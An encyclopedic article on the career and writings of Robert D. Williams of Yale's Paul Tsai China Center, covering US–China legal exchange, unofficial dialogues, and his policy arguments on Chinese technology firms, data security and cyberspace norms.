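# Robert D. Williams of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center: Career and Work

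## Education, career and posts, from CVs and staff pages

Robert D. Williams is an American lawyer who works on Chinese law, US-China relations, and the overlap between technology policy and national security. He joined Yale Law School's China center, now called the Paul Tsai China Center, as a fellow in 2012 and became its executive director in 2015. He has spent most of his career since law school there. He has also been affiliated with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

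### The Paul Tsai China Center

Paul Gewirtz, a professor of constitutional law at Yale, founded the center in 1999. In 1997 and 1998 he took leave from Yale to serve in the Clinton administration as special representative for the Presidential Rule of Law Initiative. According to his Brookings biography, *Paul Gewirtz*, he developed and led the program of legal cooperation that President Clinton and China's President Jiang Zemin agreed on at their summits in those two years. The center took up similar work at Yale. Its staff do research, teach, and run joint projects with Chinese counterparts on legal reform and US-China relations.

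The center has had three names, which can make one employer look like several. Gewirtz opened it as the China Law Center. It had become the China Center by the time ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, published its biography *Paul Gewirtz*. The date of that change is hard to determine because ChinaFile's biography of Williams, last updated on May 2, 2014, still has him at the "China Law Center", while his own later CV uses "China Center" for posts going back to 2012.

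The center got its present name with a $30 million gift from Joseph Tsai, which the law school announced on March 21, 2016, according to Yale Daily News. China Daily's *Yale receives $30m gift for China Center* (March 30, 2016) reports the same sum. Tsai, a graduate of Yale College and the law school, had practiced law in New York, moved to Hong Kong in 1995 and joined the founders of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. He was its executive vice chairman when he made the gift in honor of his father, Paul Tsai, the first student from Taiwan to earn a J.S.D., the law school's research doctorate.

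Until then the center had relied on alumni gifts, grants and support from the law school. Gewirtz told the student newspaper that the Tsai money would put the center on a "solid footing". The gift came early in Williams's time as executive director. The donor was then a senior executive of a Chinese technology company, which may matter to readers of Williams's work on technology policy. Neither newspaper mentioned any conditions on the gift.

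Gewirtz also described the center's work in 2016. Yale faculty and visiting scholars were collaborating with experts in both countries on administrative law, criminal law and the courts. Members of the center had taught courses on American foreign policy and on Chinese law, and that spring they were running a research seminar on contemporary China. They had helped arrange dialogues between senior figures from the two countries.

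The center later partnered with Brookings' John L. Thornton China Center. The Yale Daily News reported plans for an annual symposium in Washington, closed-door working meetings with Chinese counterparts, and professional training for Yale law students and young Brookings staff. Williams, speaking for Yale as the center's executive director, said he expected scholars from both institutions to publish working papers and other policy analysis, and looked forward to having Brookings scholars lecture at Yale. Gewirtz said Yale stood to gain better access to the experts and officials in Washington who work on China.

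A May 2026 opinion piece in the Buckley Beacon, *Yale College’s Waning Chinese Geopolitics Curriculum*, complained that much of Yale's activity on US–China relations takes place at the Paul Tsai China Center, which largely excludes undergraduates.

### Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues

Accounts of the center and of Williams repeatedly mention Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues. Track I refers to official talks between governments. In a Track II dialogue, experts and former officials from two countries meet unofficially, and no one speaks for a government. In a Track 1.5 dialogue, serving officials join the outside experts but attend in a private capacity.

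A meeting that other organizations ran in Beijing on October 28–31, 2025, gives an idea of how a Track II dialogue works. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), the committee and a Chinese partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund, brought together former officials and people from universities, think tanks and industry for the dialogue's eighth round. The participants talked off the record, reviewed what both governments had done on digital policy over the previous year, and discussed topics including semiconductors. Afterwards the two sides published a joint text and a list of participants.

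The case for such meetings is that people with no official position to defend can try out ideas that a negotiator could not. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) makes this argument about the think tank's own long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University on artificial intelligence and national security. By its account, participants could explore new issues before either government had fully worked out its position, and they kept meeting through periods of high tension out of mutual interest, despite having little trust in each other. This is an organizer's view of its own project, and outsiders have little to check it against because the talks are off the record. This also makes it hard to tell what any one participant contributed.

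### From Vanderbilt to legal practice

Most of the available information on Williams's early career comes from two documents. Brookings' *Robert D. Williams* (2018), a CV from November 2018, gives years for nearly every post but almost no description. Coursalytics' *Robert Williams*, an executive education listing site's copy of the longer biography Brookings wrote for him, has more detail but no dates. Both list the same degrees and clerkships.

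Williams took his bachelor's degree at Vanderbilt University. Before law school he taught at Shandong University in Weihai, in eastern China. He also worked at a research consultancy on the Asia-Pacific region, at the China Program of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and at the Institute of International Finance, an association of banks and other financial firms. The order and length of these jobs are unknown. They are not on his CV and appear only in the Coursalytics text, a secondhand copy of a biography, but there is no particular reason to doubt them.

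He then went to Harvard Law School, where he received his J.D. in 2010. In *Robert Williams’ Tribute to Professor William P. Alford*, a short piece from 2020, he wrote that he enrolled in large part because he "wanted to study international law and China's role in the world." Williams credited Alford, a Harvard professor of Chinese law and former vice dean for international legal studies, with making his time at Harvard rewarding. He also credited Alford with supporting him throughout his path to a career combining law, China and international relations.

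Tributes are meant to express gratitude, and Williams wrote this one ten years after he graduated, but his account fits the rest of the record. He had taught in China and worked on a China program before he studied under Alford, so his interest in China was not new. He does not explain in the tribute where it came from. Alford also knew the institution where Williams went to work. In 2016 he congratulated Yale on the Tsai gift and praised its "very fine work" on China.

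At Harvard, Williams directed the National Security Research Committee, a student body, and was co-founder and editor-in-chief of the Harvard National Security Journal, a student-edited online journal that first appeared in 2010. Williams and a fellow student, Anne Siders (2010), recalled in *Volume 1 Editors’ Preface* that when they proposed the journal, one of the first questions people asked was how they defined national security.

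Williams and Siders decided not to define "national security" in their preface. They compared an early National Security Council formula, about preserving the United States as a free nation with its institutions and values intact, with President Obama's much wider description, which included economic competitiveness and moral leadership as well as military power. They observed that the term could now cover climate change, financial regulation, piracy and robotic warfare as well as military strategy. A fixed definition would have excluded some of the subjects they had started the journal to discuss, and would have made it harder for the journal to adapt to quickly changing threats. Two of the topics they listed, cybersecurity and territorial sovereignty, are close to subjects Williams later worked on at Yale. Because he wrote the preface with Siders, though, it is weak evidence of his individual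 views.

After graduating he held two clerkships, which are short apprenticeships for lawyers. In 2010 he was a law clerk in the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the president and federal agencies on what the law allows. In 2010–11 he clerked for Judge E. Grady Jolly of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. He then worked for about a year, in 2011–12, as an associate at Butler Snow LLP, a Mississippi-based law firm. This was his only job in private practice before Yale.

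The Brookings CV lists him in 2018 as a member of the Mississippi and New York bars, a Mandarin Chinese speaker, and a member of the Young Leaders program of Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Hawaii. According to the longer biography, he also worked as a consultant to the State Department, though it gives neither the year nor the subject.

### Posts since 2012

The CV is the best source for Williams's years at Yale because only it gives a starting date for each title. Posts with no end date in the table were current in November 2018.

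| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Fellow | China Center, Yale Law School |
| 2013–15 | Senior fellow | China Center, Yale Law School |
| 2013– | Senior research scholar and lecturer in law | Yale Law School |
| 2015– | Executive director | Paul Tsai China Center |
| 2016– | Lecturer in global affairs | Jackson Institute for Global Affairs, Yale |
| 2018– | Nonresident fellow | John L. Thornton China Center, Brookings |
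| 2018– | Contributing editor | Lawfare |

Williams wrote or approved this list years after some of the events, but an independent source supports the early part. ChinaFile's May 2014 biography lists him as a lecturer at the law school and a senior fellow of the center, as the CV does for that year.

As executive director, Williams ran the center under its founder, Gewirtz, who was already its director and kept that title for years afterwards. Williams was not the first executive director. Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese governance and regulation, is a former holder of the post, according to Coursalytics' *Jamie Horsley*, though it is unclear whether Williams took over directly from her. Alongside this main job he held two lectureships, in which he taught courses on the legal side of US–China relations. His work for the center ranged from legal reform projects with Chinese courts and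 agencies to Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues.

Williams's posts outside Yale were lighter commitments. A nonresident fellow writes and speaks under a think tank's name while employed elsewhere, and Williams's employer remained Yale. Brookings later promoted him to nonresident senior fellow. Project Syndicate's *Robert Williams*, the author note for a commentary he co-wrote in December 2021, gives that title and still lists him as a contributing editor at Lawfare. The promotion therefore probably came between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, although publishers sometimes update such notes after publication.

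### His present role

The last dated evidence for Williams as executive director is his Lawfare author profile, *Robert D. Williams*, as it appeared in November 2025. It listed him as senior research scholar, lecturer and executive director at the Paul Tsai China Center, and as a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings. The wording was the same as in July 2024. Websites often leave author profiles unchanged for years, so the profile is weaker evidence of what Williams was doing in November 2025 than of what Lawfare was displaying.

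The Lawfare profile may be out of date. Brookings' *Experts*, the January 2026 roster of the think tank's China center, does not list Williams. It does list three other people from the Yale center: Gewirtz, its director, and two senior fellows, Horsley and the former diplomat Susan Thornton. Brookings had evidently not dropped its Yale affiliates as a group, so Williams's own affiliation had most likely ended. If it ended in the weeks after November 2025, the profile could have been right on every point. If it ended earlier, the profile was already out of date about Brookings and is less trustworthy about Yale. His absence from the roster is not direct evidence about his job at Yale.

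Williams had been a lecturer in law since 2013, but he is not among the lecturers in a preview version of Yale Law School's faculty list for the 2026–27 academic year. This suggests that he has no teaching appointment at the law school this year. The list does not show whether he still works at the center. It covers deans and other senior officers, professors, lecturers and teaching fellows, but has no section for the staff of the school's centers, so an executive director of the center who was also a senior research scholar might not appear if he did not teach. Horsley and Thornton are missing from the list too.

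The list does show that Gewirtz is now a professor emeritus. His Brookings biography still listed him as the center's director in July 2026, but by December 2, 2026, the *Advisory Board* page of China Hands, a magazine about China, gave that title to Odd Arne Westad. Westad is a historian of the Cold War and modern China who teaches at Yale. No second source confirms the change, though it would fit with Gewirtz's retirement from the faculty. If Westad has taken over, he might keep Williams as executive director or choose someone else. China Hands doesn't name the executive director. None of these sources reports that Williams has left Yale or lists another employer for him.

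## Legal exchange, unofficial dialogue and teaching

Williams's titles are better documented than his work in those positions. The fullest account of that work, a biography that Coursalytics copied from Brookings, covers legal reform, unofficial dialogue and teaching but includes no specific project, meeting or course. An article he wrote in 2013 provides some of the missing detail on legal reform.

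### Legal reform work

Legal reform work here means cooperating with Chinese courts, agencies and scholars on changing Chinese law and legal institutions. The biography lists four fields in which Williams worked with Chinese counterparts.

The first is the courts. Judicial professionalism concerns how a country selects and trains its judges, and whether they can decide cases without instructions from local officials. Transparency concerns what outsiders can see of the courts' work, such as hearings and written judgments. The biography also puts administrative litigation under this heading. These are suits in which a citizen or company asks a court to review a government agency's action, such as a fine or the refusal of a license. China has had a general statute for them since 1990. Winning one takes a judge who is willing to rule against officials, so progress in this area depends a good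 deal on judicial professionalism.

The second field, regulatory reform, included food and drug safety. The third, administrative law, included government lawyering, in which agency lawyers advise officials on whether a proposed action is legal. Williams had seen this work in the United States as a clerk in the Office of Legal Counsel. The last field, criminal justice, included alternatives to prison.

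The biography does not identify the Chinese counterparts, date the projects or describe any results. It does not credit Williams with any particular change in Chinese law, and there is no other evidence that he brought one about.

### The 2013 article on re-education through labor

Williams discussed alternatives to prison in *'Community Corrections' and the Road Ahead for Re-Education Through Labor*, which ChinaFile published on December 20, 2013. A month earlier, the Communist Party's Central Committee had announced that China would abolish re-education through labor, a form of detention without trial.

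The system depended on a distinction in Chinese law between crimes and lesser "violations", such as petty theft, drug use and public disturbance. Courts tried crimes, but the local public security bureau investigated violations, decided the cases and chose the punishments, with little or no judicial oversight. Penalties ranged from a fine or short detention to four years in a labor camp. Police sent minor offenders to the camps, as well as dissidents and petitioners (people who take grievances to higher authorities). Williams cited a reported figure of nearly 200,000 detainees.

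By then the system had critics inside China, including official ones. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors human rights there, quotes some of them in *Prospects for Reforming China's Reeducation Through Labor System*. Xinhua, the state news agency, called reform "a historical necessity" in an October 2012 commentary. Ren Jianyu, a former detainee, complained that the committees in charge could take away people's freedom for any length of time with no basis.

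Williams was more interested in a second promise in the party's decision, to improve "community corrections", which are penalties that offenders serve while living at home. They combine supervision and services such as drug counseling or job training with punitive measures such as community service. China had started pilot programs about a decade earlier and extended them nationwide in 2009, partly because its prisons were overcrowded. Dui Hua (2013), an American human rights group, also drew attention to the promise, which had attracted less notice than the abolition.

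At the time, community corrections applied only to people convicted of a crime. Williams proposed extending them to minor offenders whose cases never went to court. China could amend its law on public security punishments so that police could order these offenders to report to non-residential centers run by the Ministry of Justice. He hoped police would come to prefer this to detention. It would cost less, and he cited experience in other countries as evidence that well-designed programs reduce reoffending.

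This first step would have left the police in charge of both investigation and punishment. Williams recognized this problem and discussed several remedies. China could set up county-level courts for minor cases, modeled on English magistrates' courts or American community courts. It could reclassify violations as misdemeanor crimes. It could also strengthen administrative litigation, so that more detainees could sue and judges had more power to overturn wrongful detentions. These changes were much bigger than his first step, and he gave no timetable for them. He did not discuss the risk that, without them, police might use the new, easy-to-impose penalty on people they would otherwise have fined or let go.

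His overall view was "cautious optimism", but he thought detention without trial might continue after abolition. Some camps were already reopening as drug treatment centers that would still hold minor drug offenders, and rights groups were reporting greater use of secret "black jails". He also distrusted the official reoffending rate of 0.2 percent for the pilot programs, which he called "astonishingly low" and took as a sign that officials were choosing people unlikely to reoffend anyway. If so, the programs were missing the people who most needed help.

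China's legislature formally abolished re-education through labor on December 28, 2013, eight days after the article appeared. Other kinds of police detention survived, as he had warned. Dui Hua's *Custody and Education Worse than Reeducation through Labor?* (2013) described one that police used mainly against female sex workers and that could also last for years. The legislature ended that system in December 2019. Compulsory drug detention continues, and police can still impose short detentions for minor offenses.

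Community corrections got their own statute in December 2019, effective July 2020. It covers people with criminal sentences, including those on parole or with suspended sentences, but not the minor offenders Williams had in mind, so his main proposal has not become law in that form. Scholars also question his hopeful view of the programs. Yang (2021), in *Community Corrections Programs in China*, asked whether they amount to a new kind of informal punishment and compared them with the clan punishments that existed alongside formal law in traditional China.

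The article is good evidence of Williams's views on one of his fields in his second year at Yale. It doesn't show what he did with Chinese officials or mention any of the center's projects.

### His part in unofficial dialogues

According to the biography, Williams's work on US–China relations "involves Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues, research, and teaching". The work covers cybersecurity and technology governance, the South China Sea and regional security, and investment and trade policy. The biography doesn't separate these subjects by activity, so it is unclear which of them he discussed in dialogues and which he only studied or taught.

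Participant lists would settle this, but few organizers publish them. One exception is the Track II dialogue on the digital economy, for which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations published the full American delegation lists for six rounds: March 2019; November 2021; December 2022 and February 2023; December 2023; October 2024; and October 2025. Neither Williams nor anyone else from the center is on them. Many delegates came from business, including the insurer Chubb, the investment firm Vista Equity Partners and, in some years, Intel. These lists don't cover the second and third rounds, so Williams could in principle have taken part in those.

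Williams does not appear on any published participant list for an AI dialogue. He was a fellow at Brookings while it was holding its talks with Tsinghua University, but that is not evidence that he took part.

The committee has also run a dialogue since 2012 on maritime disputes, a subject close to his work on the South China Sea. Its page, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Maritime Issues & International Law*, names only the leaders of each delegation and describes the other members as lawyers, academics and naval experts. Williams would have fitted that description, but that doesn't establish that he took part.

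The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations held a Track 1.5 dialogue on cybersecurity. Segal (2017) described a session held that November in *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*. This topic also matches Williams's interests, but that does not show that he attended.

Other people from the center do appear in records of such meetings. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *2016 Annual Report* (2016) has a photograph of Jamie Horsley speaking at the first session of a dialogue on the rule of law and human rights in 2009, before Williams came to Yale. The committee's *2025 U.S.-China People's Dialogue* (2026) lists Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the center, among the American participants.

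The evidence for Williams's own role in the dialogues is his own biography. There is little reason to doubt its general claim, since he ran a center that helped arrange dialogues, but it does not show whether he set agendas, booked rooms or spoke in the discussions.

### The dispute over the value of such exchanges

Many people doubt that unofficial talks achieve much. Ryan Hass, who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, told Brookings in July 2026 that he had encountered this skepticism both in government and since leaving.

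The record of the digital economy dialogue gives the skeptics a fair amount of evidence. In March 2019 its participants asked for a clear and measurable definition of national security, so that governments would not restrict more trade than they needed to. In November 2021 they again asked for clear definitions, and also for renewed talks between ministers. By the December 2023 round, Washington had issued a second set of restrictions on advanced chips, and the group wanted official talks on semiconductors to restart. In October 2025 the group was still urging both governments to define security concerns narrowly, and called official contacts "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained".

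The two governments do not seem to have taken much of this advice, though they might have behaved worse without it. But the participants argued that the poor state of official contacts made Track II meetings more necessary, because these were often the only place where serious discussion still happened.

R. David Edelman, a former official who also takes part in the Brookings dialogue, made a more modest defense in the same Brookings conversation. He stressed that when unofficial experts try out an idea, governments keep "total deniability" and officials can then use some of the idea or none. Officials also rarely have time for long studies of their own. Edelman conceded that a Track II group never has better access than official negotiators and can only hope to bring better ideas.

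The Brookings–Tsinghua talks are probably the best evidence for this view. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the two teams agreed that humans, not AI systems, must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. This sequence fits the defenders' view, although both governments had their own reasons to adopt the principle. Official talks on AI began badly even after five years of unofficial ones. Hass called the Biden administration's attempt "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

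Another objection is that these meetings lend standing to Chinese institutions that have not earned it. It applies most strongly to talks about law. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Rule of Law & Human Rights* reports that Chinese participants in that series have come from the Supreme People's Court, the national prosecutor's office and the Ministry of Justice. Several rounds have discussed Xinjiang, where China has detained Uyghurs on a large scale. Sharing a platform with American judges and scholars can make those bodies look like partners in reform whether or not they change anything. The committee replies that the meetings have led experts on both sides to reconsider their own legal practices, which is very hard for outsiders to check.

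Horsley (2020) gave a fuller answer in defending official legal cooperation. She argued that cooperation had made Chinese law more predictable for American businesses and for Chinese people, and that the technical language of law gave Americans a way to raise human rights concerns. She also said it had opened political space for private American work like the center's. Horsley spent years in this field, so she is hardly neutral, but others can at least look for predictability in statutes and court decisions.

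Official programs also have a weakness, which the center's founder described early on. Gewirtz (2003) observed that summits force action because each side wants something to show for its efforts. That pressure can start a legal program, as it did in the 1990s, but it also rewards announcing a program more than doing the slow work that has to follow.

In his article on the announced abolition of labor camps, Williams asked who would decide cases, where detainees would go and whom the new programs would serve. These questions suggest a reasonable test for legal exchange. An exchange that helped Chinese officials answer them well would be worth some awkwardness about standing. It is unknown whether any of Williams's own projects did so.

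### Teaching

Williams taught courses on the legal side of US–China relations, but Coursalytics does not list their titles, years or co-teachers. He probably taught both law students and students of international affairs, since he held lectureships at the law school and the Jackson Institute.

Gewirtz's 2018 CV at Brookings lists "U.S.-China Relations", "Law in Contemporary China" and "U.S. Foreign Policy and the Law" among his teaching subjects. The first is close to the description of Williams's courses, so the two may have taught together, but the CV does not connect Williams with that subject.

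## What he has argued in print

Between late 2017 and the start of the Biden administration, Williams wrote a series of papers and articles on how the United States can protect itself from Chinese hacking and Chinese technology companies without cutting off the data, money and people its technology industry needs. He called this problem the "innovation-security conundrum" in a July 2018 article for Lawfare.

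### The 2020 collection

Hass, McElveen and Williams (2020) edited *The Future of US Policy Toward China*, a collection of 17 short papers from Brookings and the center, published that November. The papers cover subjects including climate change, North Korea and American bases in Asia. The subtitle refers to the Biden administration, but the authors wrote before they knew who had won the election.

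In a foreword explaining the purpose, Williams and Hass wrote that relations had become more adversarial and that both countries were losing their ability to solve problems. They left the causes aside and presented practical proposals. Most of the foreword summarizes the other papers, and they stressed that the authors spoke only for themselves and that some recommendations conflicted. The foreword is therefore weak evidence of Williams's views on issues such as Taiwan.

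In his own chapter, "Crafting a multilateral technology and cybersecurity policy", Williams argued that the United States could not reach its technology goals alone, because no country was technologically self-sufficient any more. The Trump administration had acted mostly by itself. Its tariffs had hurt the American economy without settling the underlying disputes, and allied governments had been skeptical of its orders against TikTok and the messaging app WeChat. Williams wanted a federal privacy law, a digital trade agreement with like-minded countries, tougher penalties for hackers, new work on international law, and a single body to coordinate technology policy. Most of this came from a longer paper he had published a month earlier, but the recommendation on international law was new.

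Williams suggested an unusual bargain over the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. Washington might stop sponsoring software that helps Chinese people get around it if Beijing gave up state-sponsored theft of intellectual property and its disinformation and censorship campaigns in the American market. Williams said this would acknowledge Beijing's fears about the free flow of information without endorsing them. But the deal would hurt Chinese internet users, which is hard to reconcile with his stated aim of upholding human rights. It would also be hard to enforce because, as he had argued two years earlier, outsiders often cannot tell whether the Chinese state is behind a theft.

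On trade, Williams took Japan's proposal for "data free flow with trust" as a model for an agreement among like-minded countries. Samm Sacks, his colleague at the center, objected in the same collection that Japan's idea depended on cutting off data flows to China and others. She preferred a certification system open to any country that met clear standards. She wanted to include non-democracies because places such as Southeast Asia would help shape the digital economy. Both wanted to give China a reason to improve its rules, but her plan does so more directly, since China could qualify by changing its practices.

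### How he separated the risks

In *Beyond Huawei and TikTok* (2020), a working paper for a University of Pennsylvania project on US–China relations, Williams argued that American officials were using "national security" to cover several different worries. Some of these worries, he said, come from the technology itself, whoever makes it, and others come from China's system of government. The paper deals with Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment, and ByteDance, which owns the video app TikTok.

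He began with the "omni-use problem" posed by technologies such as 5G mobile networks, which have civilian and military uses and serve as a base for many other products. Older mobile networks sent traffic through central hardware, where operators could inspect it. A 5G network spreads traffic across many routers run by software and connects billions of devices, so attackers have more ways in and defenders lose those central inspection points. Once cars and power grids depend on the network, a weakness in it becomes a national security problem.

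Personal data raises a similar problem. Williams listed breaches at the U.S. government's personnel office (22 million people), the health insurer Anthem (nearly 80 million) and the credit agency Equifax (147 million), all involving Chinese hackers. A foreign government could combine such records to find people it could blackmail. He thought this risk had led American officials to treat data security and national security as the same thing, and that this brought them closer to Beijing's way of thinking.

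He then gave four reasons for distrusting Chinese companies in particular:

1. Beijing says openly that it wants to lead the world in science and technology, and its plans set market-share targets for Chinese firms.
2. Its economic practices range from stealing trade secrets, which he considered a direct threat, to hiring foreign experts, which he considered ordinary competition. Subsidies and forced technology transfer fall somewhere between.
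3. The Communist Party has so much power over companies that none could credibly promise to refuse a security request.
4. Chinese technology may support repression in China or abroad, or bring Chinese censorship to American users.

The main accusation against TikTok concerned its data. In his order of August 6, 2020, President Trump said the Chinese Communist Party could use the data to track federal employees or prepare blackmail. Williams thought worry about Beijing's access was legitimate, but he noted that experts doubted how useful the data would be to spies and that many non-Chinese apps collected much the same information. He questioned whether possible access alone justified shutting a company out.

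The second accusation was censorship. The Guardian had reported in 2019 that TikTok's moderators were at one point told to censor videos mentioning Tiananmen Square or Tibetan independence. Williams saw two security arguments in this. First, an app that censors for Beijing might also hand over data to Beijing, so censorship would be evidence about who controls the company. Second, censorship could distort American public debate, though this argument is harder to act on because a ban would also restrict speech and raise a First Amendment problem. He also mentioned allegations that ByteDance helped police in Xinjiang with propaganda, but said they needed more research.

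The case against Huawei was stronger because the company builds critical infrastructure. British inspectors had found poor engineering in its products that any hacker could exploit, though Williams pointed out that few of its competitors had faced the same scrutiny. American prosecutors had charged it with fraud, breaking sanctions and stealing trade secrets. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation he cited, as much as $75 billion in state support had helped it undercut rivals' prices by about 30 percent. Williams argued that excluding Huawei from American networks would leave most of the problem in place, though he did not argue for letting it in. He had made the same argument in Lawfare in February 2019 with Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission.

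Williams did not assign one remedy to each risk, but most of them match up.

| Risk | Remedy he proposed |
|---|---|
| Companies collect and share too much personal data | A federal privacy law for all companies, whatever their nationality |
| Hackers steal data from American firms | Legal liability for software makers that leave known flaws unpatched; sanctions on hackers and those who benefit |
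| Beijing can compel a Chinese company to help it | Case-by-case review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States |
| Chinese firms gain from subsidies and rigged technical standards | Joint rules and research funding with allies; public monitoring of standards bodies |
| Technology companies assist repression | Targeted sanctions, especially over Xinjiang |

CFIUS, the committee in the third row, is a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investment for security risks. In 2019, for example, it ordered a Chinese company to sell the dating app Grindr. The table has no row for censorship and propaganda because the paper contains no specific remedy for them. He addressed them in the Brookings chapter, through the Great Firewall bargain and a proposal to extend NATO's work against disinformation to like-minded countries in Asia and elsewhere.

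The two institutions behind his work, Brookings and the China Center, both had funding from the technology industry. Williams's Brookings commentary *To enhance data security, federal privacy legislation is just a start*, written as the Biden administration was coming in, discloses that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter supported Brookings. The center's main donor had helped found Alibaba. Williams's proposals don't clearly favor American or Chinese companies. They would put new duties on American companies, and he treated as legitimate the kind of concern that led CFIUS to stop Ant Financial, an Alibaba affiliate, from buying MoneyGram, but a general preference for rules over bans would suit Chinese companies.

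### The case for bans

Supporters of a harder line had long wanted broad action. Axios' *The Chinese national security threat is bigger than Huawei* (2019) quoted a State Department official who warned about Huawei and "its siblings". Senator Marco Rubio and Federal Communications Commission member Brendan Carr later pressed the Biden administration to be tougher on TikTok, according to CSIS's *U.S. Digital Privacy Troubles Do Not Start or End with TikTok*.

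Their best argument starts from a premise Williams accepted, that ByteDance cannot refuse Beijing. If so, the company might secretly break an American privacy law when ordered to, and regulators might never find out. Sifaoui (2026), in *The USA national security framing of platform governance*, describes this as the fear that ordinary regulation cannot reliably reduce the risk from a large platform under foreign influence. A privacy law would also not control which videos the app recommends.

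Williams replied that a ban on Chinese apps would leave much of the data exposed, since Chinese hackers had stolen data from Equifax and Anthem, which are American companies. He also argued that bans weaken American complaints about China's blocking of Google and Facebook, a kind of mutual damage he had called a "reciprocity of hypocrisy" in a February 2018 Lawfare article. He added that CFIUS could deal with cases that general laws did not cover.

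The first reply shows that a ban is not enough, but it does not show that a ban is unnecessary. The last reply is a large concession, since CFIUS can force a sale. Williams's real disagreement with supporters of bans was therefore about how often to use such powers and how much evidence to require, and he never said how much. Sacks offered a clearer test, under which officials would examine what data a company collects, how it uses the data and who receives it. If they still could not verify that Americans were protected, they would bar that company from storing or sharing the data.

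The Quincy Institute quotes a 2023 news report that found no public proof that the Chinese government had spied on people through TikTok. This finding supports Williams's caution, but it doesn't address concerns about what Beijing could do in a future crisis.

In the Brookings commentary, Williams was more explicit about the limits of his main remedy, a privacy law. It would not determine where a company should store sensitive data, who should hold the encryption keys, or when police could get access. It also would not settle the dispute with Europe. The EU's highest court had struck down the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, mainly because foreigners had too little protection from American surveillance. Williams thought the court was holding Washington to a standard that EU members did not have to meet themselves, but he still advised a practical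 fix, a more court-like process for hearing Europeans' complaints.

### What happened to TikTok and Huawei

Biden revoked Trump's TikTok order in June 2021, and the Justice Department then negotiated with the company over data security. In April 2024, Congress passed a law giving ByteDance until January 19, 2025, to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to American app stores. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on January 17, 2025. The justices accepted the government's concern about Chinese access to users' data and said Congress did not have to address the whole problem at once. This answered the legal objection that the law singled out one company, but did not settle whether doing so was good policy.

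President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. CNAS's *Beyond Bans* (2025) observed that the government had threatened for five years to ban the app without following through, and that some members of Congress were already discussing banning the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's American operations. Oracle is one of its main investors, and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent. The arrangement resembles the tentative deal with Oracle and Walmart that Williams described in 2020, and his questions about data storage and access apply to it too.

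Huawei remains shut out of the United States, where the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving its new equipment for sale in November 2022. Williams's broader alternative has made less progress, as major privacy bills failed in Congress in 2022 and 2024. In *The Need for Tech Regulation Beyond U.S.-China Rivalry*, Thibaut (2025) was still arguing that attention to Chinese risks hid flaws in America's own technology system. Williams's advice on Europe came closest to what happened. The United States created a special court in 2022 to review Europeans' complaints about surveillance, and a new data agreement followed in 2023. There is no evidence that his article influenced either step.

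### Hacking and international law

Williams's main work on international rules is *The 'China, Inc.+' Challenge to Cyberspace Norms*, a February 2018 essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi had agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. Williams argued that this promise relied on distinctions between the state and private companies, and between security and commerce, that are blurred in China. He also published a short version on Lawfare, *Cyberspace Norms and U.S.-China Relations* (2018).

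He took "China, Inc." from Mark Wu, a law professor who used it to describe the close links between the party, the state and business. A company's ownership is a poor guide to these links. Williams cited research that found the founders or controllers of 95 of China's 100 largest private firms were current or former members of party or state bodies. He added the "plus" for China's very broad idea of national security, which a 2015 law extends to the people's welfare, economic development and "other major national interests". Beijing could therefore claim that stealing a company's designs served national security and so did not break the 2015 promise.

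Williams reviewed a dozen hacking campaigns to show how hard it is to identify who is responsible. Investigators traced one, Luckycat, to a former graduate student who worked at the internet company Tencent. The targets were Tibetan activists and organizations in Japan and India, which suggested a government interest, but the investigators did not explicitly link the former student to the state. In another case, American prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a nominally private security firm with reported ties to China's Ministry of State Security.

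This complicates the law of state responsibility. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide by international experts to the law of cyber operations, a state is responsible for private hackers if it has "effective control" of the operation. General encouragement or merely supplying malicious software is not enough. Williams asked whether a party committee inside a private firm could have such control, and what evidence would prove it.

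As Williams described it, China's record in United Nations talks was also uneven, because it agreed to general principles but resisted some of the rules that would help other countries enforce them. It accepted in 2013 that international law applies online, and in 2015 that states must not use proxies for unlawful acts. In 2017, it and a few other countries rejected text on self-defense and on responding to unlawful acts. He returned to the wider subject in an October 2020 Brookings paper, *International law with Chinese characteristics*.

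The two governments also disagree about what the rules are. Ku (2024), in *The Rise of China*, contrasts China's support for an international system centered on the United Nations with America's "rules-based order". Brookings' *China, the United States, and the future of a rules-based international order* notes that Beijing attacks that phrase but has not called for an end to such an order.

Williams wanted Washington to replace the yes-or-no question of state involvement with a "spectrum of national responsibility". He also wanted American officials to study the party's role in Chinese institutions more closely and to use official talks to find out how Beijing understood its promises. He argued that they would also have to explain the limits on American conduct, since no country would accept restrictions while the United States stayed vague about its own. He did not say what response each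 point on the spectrum would justify, though officials would need that guidance most.

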